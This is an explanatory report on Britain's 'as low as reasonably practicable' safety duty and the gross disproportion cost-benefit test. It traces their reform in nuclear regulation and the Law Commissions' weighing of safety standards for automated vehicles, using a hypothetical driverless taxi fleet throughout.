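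Next, the duty-holder applies recognised good practice. HSE defines this as the standards it has "judged and recognised as satisfying the law" when properly applied to a relevant case. They come mainly from legislation, approved codes of practice and government guidance, and sometimes from standards bodies or trade associations. Good practice is the minimum required, whatever the estimated risk. For example, if it calls for a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place even if someone uses the machine for only a minute.

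The operator then looks for further measures. HSE's guidance for major-hazard sites reduced this stage to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first with a list, which HSE expected to contain at least one measure in most cases. The taxi company's list might include the sensor, lower speeds at night and keeping the cars off certain roads.

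For each item, the only acceptable answer to the second question is that the measure's cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE stresses that this is different from balancing costs against benefits, because the presumption is that the duty-holder will adopt the measure. In its two clear-cut examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. The sensor lies between these extremes, so the company may need to estimate its cost and benefit in figures.

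The duty-holder also has to repeat the exercise from time to time, as knowledge and technology change.

#### Why good practice usually decides

Few duty-holders ever have to calculate risks and costs. HSE says it can decide the great majority of cases by looking at good practice, which it settles through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, safety professionals and others. Those discussions have already weighed the risk against the cost for a whole class of workplaces, so a small factory does not have to do it again. Relying on good practice also avoids false precision, since estimates of rare accidents rest on many assumptions.

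A duty-holder may use a different method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well. A precaution also does not become compulsory just because a few ambitious companies have adopted it. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. If one taxi company fitted the new sensor, its rivals would not automatically have to do the same, but they would find it harder to argue that fitting it was impracticable.

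This shortcut works less well for new technology. HSE accepts that there may be no relevant good practice in such cases, and that the duty-holder then has to apply what practice exists and compare risk with sacrifice from first principles. Many AI systems are in this position, so their developers would lose much of the predictability that ALARP offers a lathe owner.

#### Why beating a predecessor is no defence

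HSE starts from the duty-holder's own situation and asks what further risk reduction is practicable. Where that comparison is impossible, it starts from an option already known to be practicable, such as good practice. The calculation does not use the record of an older system.

An older system may also be lawful for reasons that do not apply to a new one. HSE accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable, because adding a safety feature later costs far more than including it in the original design. The owner of a new plant does not face that extra cost, so cannot use it to justify making the plant only as safe as the old one.

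Under another rule, a company has to consider only the risks under its control. HSE gives the example of a railway that raises its fares. Some passengers may switch to driving, which is more dangerous, but the railway need not work out how many will switch or how many people will die. HSE says such matters are for the government. By the same reasoning, ministers might allow driverless taxis because the fleet saves eight lives a year compared with human driving, but the company could not use that saving to justify leaving out the sensor.

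If the sensor made taxis so expensive that people went back to driving themselves, more people might die, and the company's ALARP assessment would not count those deaths. Under this division of labour, somebody in government has to check for that effect.

### Objections to the duty

#### It is vague

An engineer cannot tell from the phrase "reasonably practicable" which sensor to buy. In 2025 the prime minister appointed a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. The taskforce found in its interim report that many people in the industry wanted the phrase clarified, because its interpretation fostered risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025). The Hazards Forum, a British engineering body, describes inspectors reaching different conclusions about the same installation, and says people increasingly understand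 ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to mean as low as the regulator will permit. Some operators who ask what the duty requires learn that only a court can settle it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) confirms in its guide for inspectors that a court may make the final decision in some cases.

The burden of proof makes this worse. A company has good reason to do more than the law requires if it cannot tell how much that is and may have to prove in a criminal court that it did enough.

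HSE acknowledges that the test requires judgement but considers the flexibility an advantage, because companies can choose the method that suits them and try new ones. Published good practice gives the duty a definite meaning in ordinary workplaces such as warehouses, but it offers little guidance to a company with the first product of its kind.

#### It favours large firms

A large company can spread the cost of proving compliance over more sales than a small rival can. HSE's major-hazards guidance acknowledged that a full quantified risk assessment is time-consuming and needs great technical skill, and that operators had been reluctant to undertake one. Large firms and their trade associations may also have more influence over what becomes good practice. Fingleton (2025) observes in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that much of the nuclear industry is close to a monopoly and so has little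 financial incentive to challenge disproportionate decisions.

Some features of the duty help small firms. A firm can follow a published code without commissioning its own analysis, and HSE expects the depth of any analysis to match the risk. A rich company also can't raise the legal minimum simply by spending more, because the duty doesn't make the standards of a few leading firms compulsory.

A small firm can even find it easier to justify refusing a safety measure. Redesigning a taxi to take the new sensor costs about the same for 100 cars as for 10,000, but it would prevent far fewer deaths in the smaller fleet. The smaller fleet's owner is therefore more likely to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A small firm cannot plead that it is short of money, however, because a company's ability to pay is not part of the test. The objection is therefore strongest when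 it concerns the cost of demonstrating safety, and it is weaker where regulators publish good practice that firms can use.

#### It has no stopping point

The duty to reduce risk ends where the burden of a further control would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, though critics fear that it never ends. It does not require every possible control, continually rising standards or a workplace without accidents, and HSE lists the beliefs that it does among the "fallacies" about ALARP. An employer may even relax its controls if sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought.

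So the rule has a stopping point on paper, but regulators and companies sometimes seem to go past it in the nuclear industry. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its response to Fingleton, calls the tolerability framework well respected but says that the nuclear sector's interpretation of it has drifted towards excessive caution. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government argues that the target leads regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no benefit to health.

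Radiation protection is especially prone to this kind of drift, because regulators use a model in which every extra dose adds some risk, however small. Another reduction therefore always appears to bring some benefit, and only a firm judgement about cost can end the process. Fingleton's evidence for how often that judgement fails is hard for outsiders to check, because the main text of the review does not directly reference the consultation responses or the material behind its case studies. The government also has a strong interest in building reactors faster, but people in other countries make the same complaint.

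The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the counterpart rule for radiation, which American nuclear companies have followed for 50 years. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey calls ALARA "a fair idea" but says that in practice it forced companies to take ever stricter precautions, and nobody could be sure what counted as reasonable. Without ALARA, companies would still have to keep doses under the stated limits but would no longer have to reduce them further where possible. That would certainly end the pressure for ever stricter precautions, but it would also let companies decide whether to make even cheap reductions below the limits.

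### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission, by contrast, criticized the British duty as too lenient. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", with no mention of what was reasonably practicable. In Case C-127/05, the Commission argued that the British wording let employers avoid a responsibility that the directive had made almost absolute. It said the only permissible exceptions were for unforeseeable circumstances and exceptional events whose consequences nobody could have avoided even with all due care.

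The British government replied that British employers did have a general duty, and could avoid liability only by proving that they had met a demanding test. The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in June 2007. It held that the directive imposed a general duty of safety but did not require member states to make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. It also found that the Commission had not shown that the British wording fell short of the directive.

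The Court decided only that the Commission had failed to prove its case. It did not hold that ALARP, which weighs cost against safety, was the best approach. Still, Britain was able to keep the phrase while it remained in the Union.

### The review of the rule

HSE is reviewing the guidelines that help its inspectors decide whether a risk is ALARP. The guidelines date from 2001 and had minor updates in 2003. HSE is also preparing to publish the tolerability framework as web pages. In a notice updated in June 2025, it said there was "no intent to change the principles".

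The pressure to change the duty comes from nuclear power. Fingleton recommended in November 2025 that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define tolerable risk. The review also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk, according to Burges Salmon, a law firm that made a submission to the taskforce. This would remove the deliberate weighting towards safety that has been part of the duty since 1949.

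UK ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, but their detailed plan was more cautious. In March 2026 the government said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, after a consultation designed to maintain the protection of workers and the public. The framework itself was not under review, but the government promised that a panel of experts would define its terms for nuclear use by June, including what regulators should expect when a risk is already below the broadly acceptable boundary.

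Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the recommendations. Some of the promised risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

The UK nuclear regulators told ministers in September what they had changed or would change to speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). A new ONR policy makes clear that good practice is a regulatory concept and that the law does not prescribe it, which gives companies more room to propose alternatives. From July to September, ONR also consulted on the principles that its inspectors use to assess safety cases. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape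 new regulatory principles* (2026).

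## How the gross disproportion test is worked out

The British government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" for nuclear employers because no statute defines it. Meanwhile, regulators and engineers do their own calculation. They put a price on the deaths a safety measure would prevent, multiply it by a factor, and compare the result with the measure's cost.

Few duty-holders ever need to work out the test in figures. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* explains that HSE wrote its guidance on the subject for its own inspectors, to use where the work is too unusual for good practice to exist or where an accident could be a disaster. *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (Rushton and Finch, 2018) reports that even at major chemical sites, companies normally weigh costs against benefits without figures.

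### The formula

A duty-holder may refuse a safety measure only if

*c* > *f* × *d* × *v*

where:

- *c* is the cost of the measure to the duty-holder, less any savings it brings;
- *f* is the disproportion factor, the multiple by which the cost may exceed the benefit before the duty-holder can refuse;
- *d* is the number of deaths the measure would prevent;
- *v* is the value of preventing a fatality, the sum that officials use to represent the benefit of one fewer expected death.

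The cost and the deaths must cover the same period, such as a year or the life of a plant. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft for inspectors, frames the same test as whether the ratio of costs to benefits exceeds the factor.

The number of deaths is an average, so it need not be a whole number. A measure that removes a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would kill 50 people prevents half a death. Injuries count too, and Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, treats a major injury as a tenth of a death and a reportable minor injury as a two-hundredth (*Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA) in support of safety-related investment*, 2016).

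### The value of preventing a fatality

The current figure in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this represents the loss of life itself. The other £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost earnings, insurance and legal work.

To value the prevention of a road death, officials start from what people would pay to reduce a small risk, rather than pricing a particular person's life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of preventing a fatality is £2 million. According to Transport Scotland, the human part of the British road figure covers grief, suffering and lost enjoyment of life, and officials then add lost output and medical costs. HSE took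 the values in its 2004 checklist from a road study of this kind.

The evidence behind the road figure is old. *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, by the British transport research company TRL, notes that the willingness-to-pay method has not changed since 1997 and the method for lost output has not changed since 1993. HSE describes its values as considerably uncertain and recommends testing whether a different value would change the decision.

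Analysts also discount future costs and benefits, treating them as worth less than the same amounts today. HSE recommends a rate of 3.5 percent a year for costs but an effective rate of 1.5 percent for safety benefits, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. A cost of £100 due in 20 years therefore counts as about £50 today, while a safety benefit of £100 due then counts as about £74.

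### Which factor to use

HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no formula of its own. The factors people cite come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. HSE proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

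Raising the factor with the risk has a basis in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The pipeline operators' association UKOPA quotes the relevant passage in its *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020): the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should have. HSE's inspectors of hazardous installations apply this idea across the three regions of risk, using the scale in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*.

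| Where the figures come from | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|
| HSE's evidence on Sizewell B | Up to 3 for workers; 2 (low risk) or 10 (high risk) for the public |
| HSE's hazardous installations inspectors | At least 1, possibly 2, near the broadly acceptable region; at least 10 at the edge of the unacceptable region |
| HSE's draft checklist | More than 10 is unlikely for a plant where an explosion could kill 20 people |
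| Slides by UKOPA (2006) | Rarely above about 30 |

These figures are not entirely consistent. HSE's inspectors treat a factor of 10 as a minimum at the edge of the unacceptable region, but in the checklist it is close to a maximum. A factor of 1 is also hard to reconcile with the word "gross", since it would let a company refuse a measure that cost slightly more than it was worth. HSE's inspectors deal with this by insisting on any measure that costs up to about twice its benefit, because the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 1.

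The rail regulator is less strict than HSE. It expects a railway to adopt any measure that costs less than its benefit, and lets it reject a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For measures between these two points, it asks duty-holders to make "a professional judgement", whereas HSE presumes that they will adopt the measure.

### The chemical-plant example

HSE's draft checklist works through a chemical process that could explode, killing 20 people, seriously injuring 40 and slightly injuring 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The checklist calculates what it would be worth to remove the risk entirely, using the values of the time and no discounting:

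| Harm | Number of people | Value per person | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £8,200 |

The explosion would do £32.8 million of harm on these values, but the chance of it happening in the 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000, so the benefit of preventing it is small. HSE then multiplies that benefit by 10, because the consequences would be severe, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £82,000. A company using a smaller factor would have to justify it.

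At HSE's current value, the deaths alone would come to £11,320 instead of £6,250. An error in the estimated chance of an explosion would matter much more. HSE's inspectors accept that an estimated accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would rise to £820,000.

HSE therefore expects companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost less than three times the limit is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. If the plant's owner rejected a measure costing £150,000, which is less than twice the limit, HSE could reply that the analysis was inconclusive.

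The result also depends on what the analyst includes. In comments on the draft, published online by UKOPA (2025), industry commenters pointed out that the example leaves out the cost of cleaning up after the explosion. They added that lost business, market share and reputation can dominate some analyses. HSE does not require companies to consider these losses, although it recognises that they often influence decisions to invest in safer technology.

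### Pricing the taxi upgrade

The sensor upgrade for the hypothetical taxi fleet would reduce deaths from four a year to three, so *d* is 1. If we round the value of preventing a fatality to £2 million, the upgrade's benefit is £2 million a year. We can compare this benefit with two possible costs, £6 million a year and £60 million a year.

| Yearly cost | Cost divided by benefit | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP with a factor of 10 | Better-than-human bar |
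|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 million | 3 | Company need not fit it | Company must fit it | Company need not fit it |
| £60 million | 30 | Company need not fit it | Company may refuse | Company need not fit it |

With a factor of 10, the company must buy the upgrade if it costs up to £20 million a year. The better-than-human bar would not require the upgrade even if it were free.

The upgrade costs £6 million a year, or 0.6 pence a mile over a billion miles. If fares rose to cover this, a passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year would pay an extra £30. If everyone killed is a passenger, as assumed earlier, the upgrade lowers that passenger's yearly risk of death by 5 in a million, which is worth £10 at £2 million per death prevented. An economist might therefore object that ALARP makes passengers pay £30 a year for a safety improvement worth £10.

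A factor of 10 may also be too high for this fleet. The passenger's yearly risk is 1 in 50,000, and HSE's inspectors use 10 only for risks at the upper limit, which is 1 in 10,000 for the public. Between that limit and 1 in a million, they leave the factor to professional judgement. If the factor rises from 1 to 10 in a straight line as the risk increases, it is about 2.7 for this passenger, and the company need not pay £6 million. If the factor instead rises by the same proportion each time the risk doubles, it is about 4.5, and the company must pay. HSE endorses neither method, so whether the company must pay £6 million remains unsettled.

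How the company divides up the work can matter just as much. Suppose the £6 million upgrade consists of a £1 million camera that prevents 0.9 deaths a year and a £5 million radar that prevents the other 0.1. The camera costs about half what it is worth, so even an ordinary cost-benefit test favours it. The radar costs 25 times what it is worth, so the company could refuse it under a factor of 10. Analysing the two as a package would hide both facts. HSE's checklist guards against part of this problem by excluding "gold plating", meaning spending beyond what is needed to reduce the risk.

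### What counts as cost

Analysts usually convert Asquith's three kinds of sacrifice (money, time and trouble) into a single sum of money. Under HSE's checklist, a company can count the cost of installation, operation, training and extra maintenance, and of business lost during a shutdown needed solely to put the measure in place.

A company can count the full value of lost production only if it can't recover that production later. An oil platform that stops work for a month still has the oil in the ground, so its owner can claim little more than the interest on delayed income and some extra operating costs. If lost production is the main reason for refusing a measure, the company must also show that the measure would still be grossly disproportionate if the work were done during planned maintenance. The taxi company could not claim a week of lost fares for each car if it could fit the sensor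 during a routine service.

The company has to subtract any savings from the sensor's cost. If the sensor also prevented minor crashes and so cut repair bills by £1 million a year, its net cost would fall from £6 million to £5 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit would fall from 3 to 2.5. Some companies add such savings to the benefits instead, which would make the ratio 2. HSE notes that this can favour safety, because the disproportion factor then multiplies the savings too.

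Costs that fall on people other than the duty holder do not count. The rail regulator excludes the inconvenience to passengers when a line closes for safety work, unless the railway has to compensate them. But the benefits include reduced risk to workers, customers and the wider public. An ordinary social cost-benefit analysis would include the passengers' lost time, so the ALARP calculation can favour safety even before anyone applies a disproportion factor.

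The company's ability to pay also doesn't matter, as slides from the Ministry of Defence (MOD, 2019) confirm. Its finances can still affect the result slightly, because the rail regulator allows duty-holders to include their actual borrowing costs, and lenders may charge a struggling company more.

"Trouble" is the hardest of Asquith's three words to put a monetary value on. Fingleton reports that regulators have sometimes used it when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep operating, although ALARP does not explicitly account for a plant's wider benefits to society.

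### When a measure moves risk to other people

Some safety measures reduce the risk to one group but increase it for another. HSE's inspectors give the example of a site that stores a dangerous chemical in one large tank. Replacing the tank with drums reduces the danger to neighbours, because less of the chemical can escape at once, but increases the danger to workers, who have to keep changing the drums. An earlier version of the guidance, *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, used the example of frequent deliveries by road tanker, which would move some of the risk from the site to people along the route.

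In both cases, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit of the measure. Suppose the new sensor prevents one pedestrian death a year, but also makes the taxis brake suddenly for shadows, which causes an average of 0.25 deaths a year in the cars behind. The net benefit is 0.75 deaths prevented a year, worth £1.5 million. If the sensor costs £6 million, the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 3 to 4. With a factor of 10, the most the company must pay falls from £20 million to £15 million.

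The company has to subtract the deaths a measure causes from the deaths it prevents before multiplying by the factor. If it listed the 0.25 deaths as a cost of £500,000 instead, the factor would multiply only the deaths prevented, and a measure that killed more people than it saved could pass the test.

HSE requires duty-holders to count added risk only as far as they control it. The taxi company controls how its cars brake, so it must count collisions caused by their braking. It can leave out deaths among passengers who go back to driving because fares rise.

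### The dispute over the factor

Suppose a government has £6 million to spend on safety. It could buy the sensor and save one life, or save three by funding a road-safety programme that saves a life for every £2 million. Some economists object to any disproportion factor above 1 because money spent on expensive safety measures is no longer available for cheaper ones that would save more people.

Conventional cost-benefit analysis supports a safety improvement only if it costs no more than it is worth, but some regulators read ALARP as requiring improvements that cost substantially more than they are worth. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this conflict in *ALARP*.

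The engineer Philip Thomas has proposed a different test, the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that would be worth spending on it, given average income and how much longer the people it protects can expect to live. A J-value above 1 means the measure costs more than it is worth. Because the method counts years of life instead of deaths, it supports spending more to protect children than pensioners. People will disagree about whether that is sensible or unfair to the old.

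#### Would the money save lives elsewhere?

A private company that saves £6 million by leaving out a sensor will not usually give the money to a road-safety programme. It may reduce fares, pay its shareholders or buy more taxis. The claim that the factor leads to more deaths is therefore weak when the money would otherwise be spent privately, although the factor may still waste money. Each passenger's share of the cost exceeds the benefit by £20 a year, and passengers might reasonably prefer to keep that money.

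The claim is stronger where one public budget pays for many safety measures, as on the railways. Even there, the factor does not always affect the decision. In one of the rail regulator's worked examples, a scheme would save the equivalent of 0.6 lives a year for ten years. The scheme's total discounted cost is £6.67 million and its benefit is £9.04 million, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test without the factor.

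Godfrey and Hines (2026), in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, describe how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, used a new cost-benefit tool on recommendations from accident investigators. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, the company accepted improvements to the management of trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost, so any disproportion factor of 1 or more would have led to the same decision. It refused to alter existing train-protection equipment, partly because the change would not have dealt with the poor grip between wheel and rail that investigators had identified. Network Rail did not report adopting a measure that cost more than its benefit in any of these cases, though there are only a few of them.

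#### A margin for uncertainty

One defence of the disproportion factor is that estimates of rare accidents are unreliable. If the true risk might be ten times the estimate, a company that stops spending as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the estimated benefit may leave people badly protected.

But the true risk might also be a tenth of the estimate, so uncertainty alone does not justify always favouring the safety measure. HSE also tells companies to use cautious inputs and test their assumptions before they apply the factor, so adding a factor of 10 for the same uncertainty would count the caution twice. The defence is stronger where the calculation is probably biased against the measure, for instance because the company doing it would have to pay for the measure.

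#### Fairness to the people exposed

Others defend the factor as a matter of fairness to people who bear a risk for someone else's profit. The value of preventing a fatality reflects what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves. A pedestrian who never uses the taxis, particularly one who is offered no compensation, might reasonably refuse to accept extra danger for the same sum.

This argument also explains why the factor rises with the risk. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis counts one expected death the same whether the danger is spread over a million people or concentrated on a hundred. A higher factor at higher risk directs more spending to the hundred. An economist could reply that a firm limit on the risk any one person may face is a better remedy. The British framework already has such limits, but they are so lenient that most of the people they are meant to protect would gain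 little from them.

#### A judgement that no sum can replace

HSE treats the calculation as an aid to judgement. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the whole of an ALARP case, or as a justification for intolerable risk or plainly poor engineering. A team of inspectors decides whether a disproportion is gross.

On this view, it is a mistake to ask for the correct factor, because the courts require people to judge what is reasonable in the circumstances. Those circumstances can include public opinion. HSE warned in earlier guidance that a measure that once seemed grossly disproportionate, such as covering certain gas tanks with earth, might no longer seem so after a major accident or public inquiry. This lets the law respond to public concern, but the test can also give a company a different result for an unchanged tank because another company's tank exploded.

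The legal basis for the word "gross" is disputed. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* recounts that in *Baker v Quantum* (2011), the Supreme Court judge Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that required an employer only to do all that was reasonably practicable. Fingleton found the case law inconsistent and reported that lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark is binding.

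Fingleton wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more often. Fingleton proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of proportionality based on the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could hurt, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. The UK government preferred to keep the phrase "gross disproportion" and define it, and aimed to finalise any changes by the end of 2026.

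If a similar test ever applied to the taxi company, the clause about desirable activities would let it cite the eight lives a year that its fleet saves. The company would first have to show that the cost of the sensor would keep its taxis off the road.

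## Combining the two rules, or asking for more than either

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that advise on law reform, have made the fullest attempt to apply both rules to the same machine. Their review of self-driving vehicles led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles: Consultation Paper 3* (2020), they weighed four possible standards:

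- The vehicle is as safe as reasonably practicable, which is the ALARP duty.
- It is as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- It does not cause a "fault accident", meaning a crash for which a court would hold a human driver negligent.
- It achieves a positive risk balance, so that automated vehicles are safer overall than the average human driver.

They found a weakness in each and proposed a blend of all four.

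### The weakness in each standard

The commissions liked that ALARP obliges a company to take practicable precautions, but thought it would be hard to apply on the roads. The technology is too new to have much established good practice, and a developer has to consider a huge range of situations. Almost everyone is exposed to the risk, while some of the benefits go only to the people who use the vehicles. Roads are also far more dangerous than workplaces, with 1,752 people killed on British roads in 2019 compared with 111 killed at work in 2019–20. That greater danger seems to be a reason for using ALARP, since the duty requires more precautions as the risk rises.

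They also interpret the gross disproportion test less strictly than HSE does. They think later court decisions have moved away from requiring employers to take disproportionate measures, though employers must still justify each refusal and err on the side of caution. A taxi company facing a £6 million bill for a sensor worth £2 million a year would find it easier to refuse on this reading than under a disproportion factor of 10.

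The competent and careful driver is a demanding standard. The commissions cite an American study that put 94 percent of serious crashes down to human error, and they infer that only 6 percent involved competent and careful drivers. That goes too far, because even competent people have lapses. But their examples show why a useful vehicle might not meet the standard. An automated lane keeping system that cannot change lanes will only brake when a car comes towards it the wrong way up a motorway, whereas a person would swerve. It may also be worse at recognising a casualty lying on the ground. If regulators waited for a vehicle that matched careful drivers in every case like these, they might forgo a large fall in total deaths.

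The fault standard excuses the vehicle where a court would excuse a person. Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, has turned five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind", into formulas for safe speeds and distances. The formulas are transparent, and a developer doesn't need billions of miles of driving to show that a car follows them. But courts expect more than this from people. In the Scottish case *Jackson v Murray*, a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The driver was driving at 50 mph in a 60 mph zone, but was still liable for not slowing down at the sight of the bus. Formulas also don't cover situations that nobody wrote into them. Mobileye checked its own against 37 types of crash that account for 99.4 percent of the 6 million American collisions in a database, but it left out stationary objects and situations specific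 to bicycles and motorcycles.

A positive risk balance measures only the total risk, so it can hide who bears it. Air bags have saved many lives, but the first generation endangered children, elderly people and small women because the designers had adult men in mind. American officials attributed 291 deaths between 1990 and July 2008 to air bags. A self-driving car could likewise reduce deaths overall while failing to recognise dark-skinned pedestrians at night or people in unfamiliar types of wheelchair.

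### How the blend would work

Under the commissions' proposal, an assessor would start with the situations a vehicle might meet and ask whether it handles each one as well as a competent and careful driver would. If it does not, the shortfall may be acceptable if the situation is rare and a person who behaved the same way would not be at fault. The vehicle must also be as safe as reasonably practicable. Once it is in service, regulators should withdraw it unless automated vehicles cause fewer injuries than human drivers. The vehicles also should not shift risk onto people who gain nothing from them.

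The 13-death taxi fleet fails this test however much its owner has spent on safety, and the owner of the 4-death fleet still has to justify leaving out the sensor.

The commissions were not entirely consistent about where ALARP applies. They said vehicles should be as safe as reasonably practicable "in any event", which would cover the missing sensor. But when they explained the blend step by step, they applied ALARP to tests of whether components and systems work as intended. If it applied only there, the company would have to show that its existing sensors were reliable, but might never have to explain why it had not added another.

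They also thought the final decision could not be reduced to a formula. It depended on whether the public would accept the remaining risk, which they saw as a political question for a minister to answer on the advice of a specialist regulator. Of the 82 people and organisations who replied on this point, 59 agreed. Some of the others feared that considerations other than safety would sway the minister.

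### The replies

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3: Analysis of responses* (2022) shows how little agreement there was on the standard itself:

| Standard | Respondents (out of 89) |
|---|---|
| Competent and careful driver | 22 |
| Driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
| Safer than the average driver | 24 |
| None of these | 38 |

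The commissions asked about ALARP in a separate question, so these figures cannot show how many respondents would have preferred it to a comparison with people.

The 38 respondents who chose none of the options had varied reasons. Transport for London thought all three were too low and wanted the highest level of safety possible, in line with its aim of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the city's transport network by 2041. The developer Wayve wanted to show that its system did "the right thing", whatever the average human would do. Another developer, Oxbotica, objected that nobody could measure any of the three accurately. A few respondents, including the National Engineering Policy Centre, supported the blend.

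Five AI, also a developer, called the blend "impracticable". It asked what a regulator should do with a system that meets one standard but fails another, and warned of inconsistent decisions. This is a fair criticism of a proposal based on "balancing" four standards, but it applies much less to a rule that requires a vehicle to pass every test. For instance, a regulator could refuse any fleet that causes more harm than human drivers and also require every approved fleet to adopt all reasonably practicable measures. A developer would then know that failing either condition meant refusal, although the second would still require judgement.

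Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested another way to demand improvement, a standard that would start 5 to 10 percent above the competent and careful driver and rise by another 5 percent every other year. As before, assume that careful drivers would cause 6 deaths over the taxi fleet's billion miles. If the permitted number started 5 percent lower and fell by 5 percent every two years, it would drop below 4 after 14 years. Starting from the average driver's 12 deaths, it would take 42 years. Until then the company could leave out even a cheap sensor. Afterwards it would have to improve even if nobody knew how. A rising target is easier to check than ALARP, but it isn't based on what engineers can do at the time.

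#### On "as safe as reasonably practicable"

The commissions asked how developers could make vehicles as safe as reasonably practicable, and received 78 replies. Most recommended safety cases, testing, technical standards, monitoring after launch or better education for drivers. The University of York's Assuring Autonomy programme wanted manufacturers to justify how they handled each risk, which is similar to how ALARP works in a chemical plant.

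Other replies concerned the roads. Insurers pointed out that contractors often tar over old white lines during motorway repairs, leaving dark strips that could confuse a car's cameras. Highways England, which ran the motorways, said it might have to repair a fallen sign immediately if automated vehicles relied on it. A taxi company's ALARP assessment could oblige the company to keep its taxis off badly marked roads, but it would not oblige anyone to repaint a motorway, because the company controls only its own vehicles.

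Two law firms criticised the "reasonably practicable" standard itself. Burges Salmon said it came from superseded mining legislation, carried too much "baggage" and would cause problems for both safety and efficiency unless a statute defined it. BLM thought it had no measurable meaning and would be applied inconsistently. Both criticisms are better reasons to define the duty more clearly than to abandon it, since "competent and careful" is not a numerical standard either.

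### What the final report kept

In their final report of January 2022, the commissions replaced the blend of the two rules with a minimum standard and let ministers decide how far to exceed it. Nobody had argued during the project that the economic or social benefits of automated driving would justify more road injuries. The commissions therefore concluded that the least the public should accept was a positive risk balance compared with drivers in Great Britain.

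The commissions recommended that the transport secretary publish a measurable safety standard and that regulators take it into account. Ministers could demand a fixed percentage improvement on human drivers, perhaps rising every five years. They could also exclude from the comparison any harm caused by drivers who were drunk, drugged, disqualified or unlicensed. Whatever standard ministers chose, the commissions expected it to protect pedestrians, cyclists and other groups from facing more risk than they do now.

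One reason for going above the minimum was that courts imprison people who kill by driving dangerously. If automated vehicles only had to match the overall human record, they could occasionally crash the way drunk drivers do, and those crashes would count as "an acceptable part of the enterprise".

The chapter on the safety standard no longer mentions what is reasonably practicable. However, the regulator it describes for vehicles in service could order improvements after a crash, even if the fleet as a whole still met the standard. This is weaker than ALARP because the standard would not require the company with the 4-death fleet to look for the sensor in advance, and the regulator might consider the sensor only after somebody had been hurt.

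The government went above the minimum by choosing the competent and careful driver as its standard. The law firm Horwich Farrelly contrasted this decision with some respondents' wish for vehicles much safer than people.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

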